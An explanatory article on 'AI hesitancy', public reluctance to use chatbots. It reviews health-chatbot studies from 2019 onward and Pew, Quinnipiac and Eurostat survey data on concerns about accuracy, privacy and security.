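# AI hesitancy: public reluctance to use AI chatbots, and the concerns about accuracy and security behind it

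## What AI hesitancy means and how it is studied

AI hesitancy is reluctance or delay in using an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is available. It ranges from mild doubt to firm refusal, and most research on it concerns chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply to questions in ordinary language. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, while the other 51% did not. The size of the increase is uncertain because the question changed, though the older wording ("Have you ever used") should if anything have produced more yes answers, since it counted people who had tried a chatbot only once.

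Many people who use AI distrust it. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by phone in March 2026, and 51% said they use AI tools for research, up from 37% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Only 21% trust what AI produces most or almost all of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust*. At least three in ten adults therefore do research with a tool they don't usually trust. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the Pew survey that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, a larger share than in the older age groups. Yet 48% of under-30s expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

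### Where the term comes from

The phrase "AI hesitancy" entered research through health care. In 2019 Tom Nadarzynski of the University of Westminster and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people about health chatbots, and used the phrase for one theme in the answers, a mix of worries about accuracy, cybersecurity and lack of empathy. Miles, West and Nadarzynski (2021) used it again in *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity*. Wu, Summers and colleagues (2024) put it in the title of *AI Hesitancy and Acceptability*, a survey of people with diabetes and other long-term conditions. More recently, *Psychological and Contextual Factors of AI Acceptance Among Informal Caregivers* (September 2026) describes a hesitancy to use AI among the general population.

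The term "AI hesitancy" echoes "vaccine hesitancy", which the World Health Organization (WHO) listed among ten threats to global health in January 2019. A WHO working group had defined vaccine hesitancy in 2014 as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccination despite availability of vaccination services". Under this definition, a parent with no clinic nearby is not hesitant. *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North* (2021) explains that the idea drew attention to doubts that researchers had missed by counting only acceptances and refusals. Only 2 to 3% of American parents refuse childhood vaccines, but 20 to 40% of those with small children have some doubts. Counting refusals therefore misses nearly all of the doubt, just as counting people who avoid chatbots misses everyone who uses one warily.

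AI research has inherited an ambiguity from the term "vaccine hesitancy". The WHO group's definition covers delay and refusal, which are behaviours. *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North* treats hesitancy as an attitude and refusal as a separate behaviour, so a worried parent who vaccinates on schedule still counts as hesitant. Research on AI needs to include both people who use it reluctantly and people who refuse to use it.

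The comparison with vaccine hesitancy has an important limit because scientists broadly agree that people should take vaccines, but there is no such consensus about using chatbots in general. A chatbot's reliability depends on the product, the question and the year, so a person who doubts one may be right.

### What it is not

Suppose a clinic invites a patient to describe her symptoms to its chatbot, and she phones instead because she isn't sure the program will understand her. That is AI hesitancy. Four other things can look the same from outside:

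- Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgement to a machine's when the machine's is as good or better. Someone takes a friend's advice about whom to date over a matching program's, though the program has the better record.
- Lack of access or skill keeps away people who might be perfectly willing. A retired bus driver would like help with a pension letter but doesn't know how to open a chatbot.
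- Lack of interest involves no reluctance at all. A gardener of forty years' experience has no question she wants to ask one.
- Disapproval of AI's effect on society is a view about the world and need not govern what a person does. A teacher thinks AI will ruin young people's job prospects, and drafts worksheets with it every Sunday.

The term "algorithm aversion" applies only where the machine's judgment is at least as good as a person's, while "hesitancy" applies whichever is better. Experimenters can establish that the machine is at least as good in tasks with known right answers, but this is hard to show in other tasks. Some of the preference for people seems to have little to do with competence. *Unpacking public resistance to health Chatbots* cites evidence that people would rather consult doctors than chatbots even when both have the same level of expertise.

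Lack of skill is easier to separate from unwillingness when a survey asks people why they don't use chatbots. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, of whom 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. About 40% of these non-users named a lack of skill or knowledge as a key obstacle. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, so the share may not hold for Italy as a whole. The result does show that "non-user", meaning anyone who says they never use chatbots, is a much wider category than "hesitant".

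Disapproval of AI is the hardest to separate from hesitancy, because it can become a reason not to use AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for avoiding these tools. Environmental impact came up 25 times and the conduct of AI companies, including how they train their models, 24 times. General mistrust of the systems came up 13 times. A scientist who objects to the environmental impact may still think the code is excellent. But reluctant people often object to both the ethics and the quality of AI, so these distinctions are more useful for classifying reasons than people. KSL's *BYU study examines why people are reluctant to use artificial intelligence* lists output quality, risk, ethics and loss of human touch together.

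### Accuracy, security and privacy

A man might ask a chatbot whether he can combine ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. If he doubts the answer, his concern is accuracy. If he fears that a thief or a software fault will expose the conversation, his concern is security. If he minds the company itself keeping the conversation, and perhaps training its next model on it, his concern is privacy. He can have this last concern even if the company is doing exactly what its terms allow. Better answers would settle the concern about accuracy, and better protection would settle the one about security, but the privacy concern calls for different rules about what a company may do.

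Questionnaires often combine security and privacy. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) asks people for the main reason they don't use chatbots more, and one option is "Worried about privacy and security". Pew Research Center asked the general public whether AI will make their personal information more or less secure, and 71% chose "less secure". It asked non-users about how their personal information "will be used", which is closer to privacy. Someone who dislikes data collection but has never thought about hackers could express concern on both questions. The two worries are also linked, since conversations that a company stores can be stolen. Such answers therefore don't show how much reluctance is about security alone.

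Surveys usually ask about accuracy in a separate question, but the answers measure perceived accuracy, which is how correct people believe a chatbot to be, rather than how often it is wrong. For example, in a 2024 survey by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 56% of AI users were not confident that health information from chatbots was accurate.

### A different product in 2019

The technology people doubt has also changed. Miles and colleagues, who collected their answers in May and June 2019, describe most chatbots of the time as following rules, so that question A produces response B. Most of their participants had no prior knowledge of chatbots and judged the idea from a video and a transcript. Experience with chatbots could be discouraging. The interviewees in *Exploring the potential of mobile health interventions to address behavioural risk factors*, a study of Asian populations,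 knew them mostly from customer service, where the programs wasted their time and often failed to understand the question. Even in early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Wu and colleagues gave Alexa and Siri as examples of AI chatbots.

By late 2026, "chatbot" normally means a general-purpose system that composes its own replies. Savoldi and colleagues contrast these systems, which can write, translate, code and tutor, with earlier tools built for one job. Health services also use the newer technology for narrow jobs. University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026) describes Asa, an AI receptionist that invites patients to book cervical screening over WhatsApp.

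A respondent in 2019 who thought a chatbot would misunderstand anything complicated had a fair view of most chatbots at the time, but that finding is not evidence about current ones. Findings about people's preference for a human, or their concerns about who holds their data, probably stay relevant longer because they depend less on how good the answers are.

### Reasons, intentions and behaviour

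Researchers measure hesitancy in three main ways, and the results often disagree.

A stated reason is the explanation a person gives, or picks from a list, for not using a chatbot. When there is a list, the results depend a good deal on what it contains and how people can respond. In a Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues had non-users rate five possible reasons separately, and majorities accepted four of them, including lack of interest, privacy and accuracy. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* asks for a single main reason, so a person with three equally strong reasons can report only one. None of the five reasons in the Pew survey is ethical or environmental, so someone who avoids chatbots because of their energy use may well be counted as "not interested".

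Intention to use is how likely people say they are to use a chatbot in future. Acceptability is a similar measure of how willing they say they are to use a service, usually before they have tried it. Both depend on exactly what is on offer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 30% thought it likely that they would use a health chatbot in the next 12 months, but 65% said they would like to trial the one the research team was building. Part of the gap comes from the format, since the trial question had no "unsure" option and fewer people answered it. But even if everyone who skipped either question is counted as a no, the shares are 23% and 41% of the full sample. A trial with a named team is a smaller and more definite commitment than using health chatbots in general over the next year. Miles and colleagues caution that people in their own study were imagining illnesses they didn't have, and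 that willingness may be a poor predictor of motivation. They recommend surveying people who can try a working chatbot.

Measures of what people do also have limits. Company logs record use precisely but, as Savoldi and colleagues point out, they cover only users. Surveys also reach non-users, but their results depend on wording. In February 2026 Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults do not use chatbots; a month later only 27% told Quinnipiac that they had never used AI tools. "AI tools" is the broader term, and someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up counts as a non-user in Pew's survey but not in Quinnipiac's. It is also unclear what counts as use. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

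Low use of chatbots does not prove hesitancy, because people may have other reasons for not using them, such as poor access. *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North* describes a study that found low childhood vaccination both in Detroit's wealthy white suburbs and in its mostly Black inner city. The researchers attributed the suburban figures to hesitancy and the inner-city figures to poor access, without asking whether hesitancy played a part there too. Researchers could make the same mistake with chatbots, for example by assuming that graduates who don't use them are hesitant and that pensioners who don't use them lack access. Some people also use AI against their wishes, so use does not rule out hesitancy. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that employers and clients force some artists to use it.

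The reasons people give for not using chatbots can also differ from the factors that predict their intentions. Privacy ranks high among the reasons that American non-users accept, but worry about privacy made no detectable difference to intention in Wu and colleagues' sample. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because different populations answered different questions. One plausible reading is that people can sincerely worry about privacy without that worry determining whether they intend to use a chatbot.

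### The dispute over the word

Some writers object to the term "hesitancy" because it implies that people will eventually use AI. *AI Veganism*, a 2025 essay from Georgia Tech, points out that the usual adoption curve treats hesitant people as late adopters who will come round. It proposes veganism as a better comparison, because people become vegans for ethical, environmental or health reasons that do not fade with exposure to meat. Each reason has a parallel in AI: the use of creators' work without consent, the electricity and water that computing consumes, and the fear that relying on AI makes people lazy or dulls their thinking. Some of the people who refuse AI are college students, who are normally among the first to adopt new technology.

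Studies of people who refuse AI give this objection some support. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), on queer artists, treats non-use as a way to reclaim agency and compares the artists to Luddites who saw that the future being offered was not meant for them. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), 12 of 60 LGBTQ+ respondents felt negative about using chatbots in their lives, and better design or stronger safeguards would probably make no difference to some participants. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) found older Korean immigrants turning down digital services that felt emotionally or practically risky and taking part in other ways that suited them. Because these studies cover particular groups, they show that settled, reasoned refusal exists but not how common it is.

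Some work on AI hesitancy does treat it as a problem to overcome, as critics say. *Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace* states that aim in its title. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* presents trust as the key to adoption and adds that adopting AI arguably won't be optional in the near future. By contrast, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* asks whether workers want AI to "augment" them at all, and urges researchers to study non-use instead of designing "better" models. There was a similar dispute in vaccine research, where MediaWell's *Finding common ground in vaccine hesitancy* faults officials for assuming a single anti-vaccine attitude when people had many different reasons.

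The alternative terms also have problems. "Underuse", the word in *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, implies that there is a correct amount of use. "Resistance" and "refusal" leave out the undecided. "Non-use" is neutral, but it includes people with no interest or no internet connection and excludes people who use AI reluctantly. The argument for "hesitancy" is that it covers the whole range from doubt to refusal, and that researchers can use it without assuming that the reluctance is mistaken or temporary.

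Whether a doubt is mistaken depends on the evidence. The usual standard is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its actual performance justifies. A hesitant person may rely on a system less than its performance justifies, or exactly as much. But this standard applies only to doubts about performance. If an illustrator objects to how a company obtained its training data, evidence that the system is accurate does not address her objection.

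## Interviews and early surveys about health chatbots

Nadarzynski, Miles and colleagues coined the term "AI hesitancy" in their 2019 study, *Acceptability of artificial intelligence (AI)-led chatbot services in healthcare*. They began with 29 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a list of topics but also asks about other things the person mentions. They grouped the responses into themes and used these to write a 24-item questionnaire, which they advertised on social media. 216 people completed it online.

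Some press accounts confuse the two stages. Verdict reported 216 recorded interviews, while Health Exec's *AI chatbots have a future in healthcare, with caveats* correctly gave 29 interviews and 216 survey responses. The mistake makes the evidence sound much more detailed than it is, because nobody asked the 216 survey respondents what they meant by their answers.

### What the interviewees feared

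The team named its three themes "understanding of chatbots", "AI hesitancy" and "motivations for health chatbots". Most interviewees did not thoroughly understand what chatbots could do, according to *'AI hesitancy' is hindering the potential of medical chatbots, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The hesitancy theme covered doubts about accuracy and cyber-security, and a belief that software could not empathise. Many interviewees did not want to give up human sympathy for convenience. Zhang (2021) later found the same three concerns, although participants also saw AI as useful for confirming a doctor's opinion and preparing for a consultation.

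*How AI hesitancy is hindering healthcare* reports that people were more reluctant when the illness was serious. Two of the three worries plausibly grow with severity. A wrong answer about chest pain could kill someone, whereas one about a cold would lead to a few days of the wrong remedy. People also most want sympathy when they are seriously ill, because serious illness is frightening. Accordingly, participants were open to getting general health information from a chatbot, but not advice about their own case or the results of an examination.

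Interviews can clarify what people are worried about. Someone who ticks "privacy" on a form might be thinking of a hacker, an insurer or a husband who reads her phone, and an interviewer can ask which. But 29 interviews cannot show how common a worry is, because the researchers did not choose the interviewees at random and what people mention depends partly on what the interviewer asks. The interviews also cannot show whether a worry changes behaviour, since someone who talks at length about hackers might still use the chatbot when the surgery is closed.

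### Who said yes

The survey, meant to quantify these themes, found that 67% of respondents thought they were likely to use a health chatbot within 12 months, which it counted as acceptance. Only 6% had heard of a health chatbot before, and 3% had used one. Most would use one to find local health services (80%), look up general health information (78%) or book an appointment (78%). Yet 73% preferred to discuss their health with a doctor, so at least four in ten respondents both preferred a doctor and expected to use a chatbot. About half were unsure whether they could trust a chatbot's advice.

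The researchers calculated odds ratios to see which factors were associated with acceptance. An odds ratio divides the odds of acceptance in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference, above 1 means the first group had higher odds, and below 1 means it had lower odds.

| What respondents reported | Odds ratio for acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing chatbots as useful | 5.10 | 3.08 to 8.43 |
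| A positive attitude to them | 2.71 | 1.77 to 4.16 |
| Seeing them as trustworthy | 1.92 | 1.13 to 3.25 |
| Disliking talking to computers | 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.99 |
| Poorer IT skills | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.78 |

The odds ratio of 0.32 compares odds rather than probabilities, so it does not mean "a third as likely". If 67 out of 100 people with good IT skills would use a chatbot, the odds are about 2 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.32 would lower them to about 0.65 to 1, or 39 out of 100 people. That is a large difference, but the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a very large effect to a modest one. The interval for disliking computers only just excludes no effect.

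Usefulness has the highest ratio, well above trustworthiness, which might suggest that people hold back more because they see no point in chatbots than because they distrust them. But the researchers tested each factor separately, and people who find chatbots useful probably also tend to like and trust them, so the five ratios overlap. "I think this would be useful" is also close to "I would use this", so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. This second problem applies less to IT skills, because people were rating themselves rather than chatbots.

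The study concluded that most internet users would be receptive to health chatbots, but its sample of 216 people who chose to answer a social media questionnaire about them is weak support for such a broad claim. Nadarzynski and a different group of colleagues found less enthusiasm when they surveyed patients directly. *Acceptability of artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled chatbots, video consultations and live webchats* describes a pencil-and-paper survey of 257 patients at three sexual health clinics in Hampshire, England, which found little support for chatbots as a source of sexual health advice. Self-selection may explain part of the difference, but the clinic patients had also come in person already and were asked about a narrower topic.

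Studies nonetheless usually find moderate acceptance. *Perceptions and Needs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care to Increase Adoption*, a 2022 review, covered 26 studies of AI in health care, including five about chatbots. It found at least moderate acceptability in all of them, though in one only for minor conditions.

### Two other groups

Men in Malaysia who have sex with men have unusually strong reasons to care who sees what they ask a chatbot, because both secular and Shariah law there criminalise sex between men. For *Formative Evaluation of the Acceptance of HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2022), Peng, Wickersham and colleagues ran five online focus groups with 31 of these men between July and September 2021. They recruited participants through dating apps and let them use false names and keep their cameras off. Each group watched a 90-second video about chatbots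 and then discussed whether a chatbot could encourage HIV testing.

Most of the men liked the idea, but some raised the same worries about accuracy and empathy. Some doubted that the information would be correct, though one thought a chatbot would be more credible than people, who might hide or twist facts. Six of the 31 doubted that it could give emotional support. One said "there's no replacing the human element", particularly for someone taking a first HIV test. Another six expected it to fail on complex questions, and some of them had used chatbots that kept offering the same useless solution. One participant suggested having a human counsellor available for questions the program could not answer.

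These men often saw the chatbot as the safer option for privacy. One said he told a nurse why he had come, and the news passed from nurse to nurse until everyone knew. Another lived in Putrajaya but went to a different state, Johor, to be tested. They feared gossip and judgement, which they would not face from a program. They still cared where the chatbot was hosted, and most preferred the website of a clinic or a sympathetic charity to Facebook or Instagram, where they would have to register with personal details. Some also feared legal trouble if it gave out information about drugs. The 2019 interviewees worried about security too, but the Malaysian discussions show that a person can see a chatbot as protecting his privacy from some people while exposing him to others.

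In Britain, Aswini Misro of the company YouDiagnose Limited asked people to choose between a chatbot and a nurse for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, at their nearest accident and emergency department. The result appears as a short abstract in *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting* (2025). After trying a medical chatbot, 59 of 74 UK residents chose the nurse and 15 chose the chatbot. Their main objections were that the chatbot:

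- did not justify its decisions (67 people)
- was unemotional and detached (59)
- was inflexible (58)
- might not be accurate (44)

Doubt about accuracy was the least common of the four objections, though more than half had it. The most common objection, about unexplained decisions, is related to accuracy because a patient who hears no reasons has little way to judge whether a decision is right. At least eight of the 15 people who chose the chatbot must have done so despite sharing that objection.

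The 20% who chose a chatbot here and the 67% who accepted one in 2019 answered different questions. Someone willing to use a chatbot can still pick a nurse when offered both, and people would want a nurse most in an emergency department. Misro also excluded 28 people for poor digital literacy. If the 2019 survey's link between IT skills and willingness holds here, they would have been less willing than average to use a chatbot. If all 28 had chosen the nurse, the chatbot's share would have been 15%. The abstract's title includes the claim that medical AI "outperforms", but the abstract gives no accuracy measurements, so it does not show that the 59 people who chose the nurse were mistaken.

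### How the illness changes the answer

Miles and two colleagues tested the effect of serious illness directly in their 2019 survey of 237 UK adults. In a pilot, 37 people rated 40 conditions from the National Health Service's website for severity and stigma. The researchers chose 12, which ranged from head lice to coughing up blood. For each one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to let a general practitioner (GP, a family doctor), a chatbot or a combination of the two find out what was wrong and recommend treatment. These are the average ratings that Miles and colleagues report:

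| Imagined condition | GP | GP with chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, little stigma | 4.65 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| Severe, stigmatised | 4.20 | 3.44 | 2.85 |
| Mild, stigmatised | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| Mild, little stigma | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.52 |

For mild conditions, people had little preference between the doctor and the chatbot. For severe ones, their preference shifted sharply towards the doctor, and the chatbot's average score fell from 3.48 to 2.68. People's answers to a general question about whether they would use "a health chatbot" therefore depend on which illness they have in mind.

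Stigma mattered much less. Across mild and severe conditions, it raised the chatbot's average only from 3.02 to 3.14. All of that gain came from severe conditions, where stigma also made people less keen on seeing a GP. *Acceptability of chatbot versus General Practitioner consultations for healthcare conditions* (Miles, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, says that stigma increases acceptance for mild conditions, but the published averages show a slight fall.

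The published statistics also appear to contain a misprint. The paper reports partial eta squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation in ratings that a factor explains, as 0.38 for severity and 0.65 for stigma, which would make stigma the stronger influence. But the paper's own test result for stigma, an F value of 12.99 with 2 and 372 degrees of freedom, gives (2 × 12.99) ÷ (2 × 12.99 + 372), or about 0.065. The decimal point seems to be misplaced, and severity had by far the larger effect.

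In the table, the combined service of a doctor with a chatbot got nearly the same rating for every condition. For severe illness, people rated it about a point lower than a doctor alone. Miles suggests that people give more weight to the part of the service they dislike. They may also have thought the chatbot would make it harder to see the doctor, since the published paper mentions a perception that chatbots could affect access to health professionals. If so, some of the reluctance comes from concern about losing access to a doctor and has little to do with the chatbot's quality.

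Miles suggests that severity matters because people may be unsure whether the chatbot is competent, whether it follows safety rules and who would take the blame for a wrong diagnosis. People in distress may also prefer a health professional. The survey collected only ratings, so it cannot distinguish between these reasons.

It is unclear how well the ratings predict behaviour. The Facebook advertisement invited people to give their views on AI in health care, so it probably attracted those who already had some, and Miles excluded almost a third of cases because of missing data. The illnesses were also imaginary, so participants' choices had no practical consequences, such as waiting three weeks for the GP or sitting in a waiting room with neighbours. One Malaysian participant pointed out that worries about needing a test tend to come late at night, when there is nobody to talk to. The alternative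 to a chatbot then may be a search engine or nothing.

### After ChatGPT

Recent interviews suggest that only some of the worries people had about chatbots in 2019 have faded, even though general-purpose chatbots are far more capable than the programs people had in mind then.

*Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education*, a July 2026 study of patients, caregivers and nurses, found that participants generally supported using chatbots to inform patients, but concerns about accuracy, transparency and fit with the individual patient made their support conditional. One participant was willing to see chatbots introduced but said the technology "still feels not advanced enough". Patients and caregivers who had never used a chatbot relied more on health professionals and were warier of information from chatbots.

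*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies published since 2022. Concerns about credibility and trust were the most common barrier, appearing in 13 of the studies, particularly where answers had no sources or had sources that were hard to interpret. Five studies reported that people thought the tools unsuitable for complex, urgent or emotionally charged situations, and four reported concerns about privacy or data security. These are counts of studies, so they do not show what share of patients distrust chatbots.

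People have also remained reluctant to use chatbots for serious illness. In interviews about reproductive health for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), American women preferred professionals for serious or emergency concerns, although most had made health decisions using information from a chatbot. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, an October 2026 survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 59% of respondents were likely to ask ChatGPT about medications but only 30% were likely to use it to diagnose themselves. People made much the same distinction in 2019 between general information and advice on their own case.

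Poor understanding is still a theme among some groups. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a UK study from April 2026, identified four main themes in what people said about generative AI. Two were lack of knowledge and mistrust. Another was training and willingness to learn, so people who did not know how to use the technology did not always refuse it.

The worry about empathy has changed the most. Five of the studies that Alon and Levkovich reviewed list emotional or interpersonal comfort as a reason for using AI. People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on the use of chatbots for mental health, often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgement. Their accounts show that some people value a chatbot because it is not a person. But they had chosen to use chatbots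 in this way, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who once thought a machine could not comfort them.

Making a chatbot sound more human does not reliably win over the rest. According to the University of Surrey, many patients found it suspicious when a National Health Service chatbot told them they could chat to it as if it were a real person. Two of the Malaysian men had similarly advised in 2021 that a chatbot should converse smoothly but not pretend to be human.

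The biggest change since 2019 is in experience: only 3% of respondents had used a health chatbot then, whereas about two-thirds of those in the October 2026 Saudi survey had used ChatGPT for health. People who use ChatGPT still have doubts about it. *Comparing Perceptions of ChatGPT Use in Health Attitude Contexts*, another Saudi survey from 2026, included 194 ChatGPT users. Of these, 84% found it quick and easy to learn, but only 25% gave a favourable answer about the accuracy and reliability of its health information, while 45% gave an unfavourable one. More than half saw security risks.

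## National surveys of people who do not use chatbots

Most studies of health chatbots relied on volunteers, so they cannot show how common a worry is in a whole population. National surveys can, because researchers choose whom to invite. Pew Research Center ran the most detailed national survey of non-users in the United States from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of the 5,119 adults who took part, 2,502 did not use chatbots, and Pew asked all of them why.

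Pew drew these people from its American Trends Panel, a group of adults who regularly answer its surveys. Since 2018 it has recruited panel members by mailing letters to a random sample of home addresses and inviting the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. Most respondents answered online, but 189 answered by phone. Pew weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population on age, education, race, how often people use the internet and several other characteristics.

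Of the panel members Pew invited to this survey, 87% responded. But only 12% of people had responded to the original recruitment surveys, 74% of those had agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. People who dislike giving out personal details may well refuse to join a panel that asks about income, religion and voting. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young people or of people who rarely go online, but not for a shortage of people who guard their personal details, so the survey may understate concern about privacy. The margin of error, 2.2 percentage points for non-users, covers only random sampling error.

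### Who does not use chatbots

Age makes the largest difference. Among adults under 30, 34% never use chatbots, compared with 77% of those aged 65 and over. Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Men and women differ by only three points, and Republicans and Democrats by one.

Some of these non-users cannot be hesitant, because they have never heard of chatbots. Pew asked about awareness separately, so subtracting the share of people who have never heard of chatbots from the share who do not use them gives a rough estimate of how many know about chatbots but do not use them.

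| Group | Do not use chatbots | Have heard nothing about them | Know of them but do not use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 34% | 5% | 29% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 39% | 7% | 32% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 58% | 11% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 77% | 30% | 47% |
| All adults, February 2026 | 51% | 13% | 38% |
| All adults, August 2024 | 66% | 28% | 38% |

The last column is based on the assumption that everyone who uses a chatbot has heard of chatbots. If that is right, about a quarter of American non-users had heard nothing about them. The gap in non-use between the youngest and oldest adults also shrinks from 43 points to 18. The gap between people in their fifties and early sixties and people over 65 disappears, so the oldest group's higher non-use seems to come from not having heard of the technology.

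Non-use fell by 15 points over 18 months from 2024, and so did the share of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots. The share who knew about chatbots but did not use them stayed at about 38%, though the people in this group probably changed as some started using chatbots and others heard of them for the first time. The change in Pew's wording also slightly hides a decline in this group, because people who had tried a chatbot once and given up counted as users in 2024. Even so, most of the fall in non-use could have happened without any fall in hesitancy.

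### The reasons they accept

Pew showed non-users five possible reasons in random order and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Gottfried and colleagues report the results. The last column here converts the figures for major reasons into shares of all US adults.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor | Major reason, as a share of all adults |
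|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 83% | 31% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% | 28% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% | 15% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% | 2% |

Multiplying each share by 0.51, the proportion of American adults who do not use chatbots, converts it to a share of all adults. The result is about 28% for personal information (0.51 × 54%) and about 23% for accuracy (0.51 × 45%). So nearly a quarter of American adults avoid chatbots and give distrust of their accuracy as a major reason.

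Privacy was a major reason for not using chatbots for 28% of adults, and accuracy was for 23%. These shares cannot simply be added, because the same person could name both reasons. The five major-reason shares add up to 191% of non-users, so the average non-user named almost two. The published figures do not include how many people named both privacy and accuracy. The share of adults who named at least one of the two is therefore between 28%, if everyone who named accuracy also named privacy, and about 50%, if almost nobody named both.

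When minor reasons are counted along with major ones, 79% of non-users gave concern about personal information as a reason and 76% gave concern about accuracy. At least 55% must therefore have had both concerns (79 + 76 − 100), so addressing only one would leave many non-users with the other.

Two-thirds of non-users (67%) think it unlikely that they will use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who say "not at all likely". Another 12% are unsure, 16% say "somewhat likely" and 5% think it more likely than that. If everyone who called it at least somewhat likely started using chatbots, and no current users stopped, non-use would fall from 51% to about 40% of adults.

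### What "not interested" can mean

Lack of interest is the most common answer. It doesn't mention accuracy or security, but it may still reflect those concerns. Pew's question does not distinguish people who have no use for a chatbot from people who lost interest after one gave them a wrong answer, for example about their pension.

Among non-users, 83% accepted lack of interest as a reason and 76% accepted distrust of accuracy, so at least 59% accepted both. This is at least seven in ten of the uninterested. Distrust may have made them lose interest, or they may never have been interested and agreed with a criticism that sounded reasonable. The second possibility is especially plausible for people who had heard nothing about chatbots before the survey, because their distrust cannot come from experience.

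Only 16% of non-users said that lack of interest was not a reason at all. They make up about 8% of American adults, and they are the non-users most likely to want to use a chatbot but hold back or not know how. The rest are harder to classify. Someone who gave lack of interest as a minor reason and privacy as a major one might start using chatbots if their data were safer, but the survey had no question about what would change people's minds.

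The list of reasons also limits what people could say. It has no item for ethical objections, cost, or a preference for asking people, and no space for other reasons. The survey gives a good estimate of how many non-users distrust chatbots' accuracy, but not of how many avoid chatbots because they fear a leak, since its item on personal information is mainly about privacy.

Pew asked about security elsewhere in the survey, but about AI in general rather than chatbots. Only 3% of adults expect AI to make their personal information more secure, while 71% expect AI to make it less secure. Non-users make up only 51% of adults, so at least 20% of adults use chatbots and expect AI to make their information less secure. That is at least four in ten chatbot users. Some of them may be thinking of scammers who use AI, or of banks and hospitals that adopt it, and avoiding chatbots would not protect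 them from either.

### Disapproving of AI and using it

A low opinion of AI's effect on society predicts chatbot use even less well. Only 14% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 48% expect a negative one. They are also the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on their own lives, with 37% expecting it to be negative and 20% positive. Yet 66% of them use chatbots, so at least 14% of adults under 30 both use chatbots and expect AI to have a negative effect on society.

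The same share of upper-income adults, 66%, use chatbots, but only 33% of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society, 15 points lower than in the comparison group. In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap has since closed, but women are still more pessimistic about AI. Among women, 33% expect it to affect them badly and 17% expect it to affect them well, while men are about evenly split.

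Some groups that use chatbots more are also more positive about AI. Asian Americans are the racial or ethnic group most likely to use chatbots (70%) and the only one in which more people expect AI to help them personally than to harm them. Older adults use chatbots least but are less negative about AI than young adults, partly because more of them are unsure. Among those aged 65 and over, 21% said they did not know how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30.

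### Main reasons and all reasons in Europe

European figures seem to contradict Pew's. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, the technology behind modern chatbots, in the three months before its 2025 survey. The survey had around 330,000 respondents, according to Our World in Data. Among non-users, 64% gave "no need" as their main reason, 14% were not sure how to use the tools, 9% did not know they existed, and only 7% named privacy and security.

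The 7% is low largely because people could give only one main reason. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, offered non-users the same set of reasons but let them choose more than one. In Spain, 67% said they had no need for generative AI, almost the same as the European figure, but 44% cited concern about privacy, security or protection. Some of the difference may reflect a real difference between Spain and the European Union as a whole, but most likely many Europeans are concerned about privacy and gave lack of need as their main reason.

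*Individuals*, a listing of the Eurostat data by the European Institute for Gender Equality, gives every answer non-users could choose: no need; did not know the tools existed; did not know how to use them; concerns about privacy, security or safety; and other. None of these mentions accuracy. A respondent who thinks chatbots make things up has to choose "no need" or "other", so the European figures cannot show how much non-use comes from doubts about accuracy.

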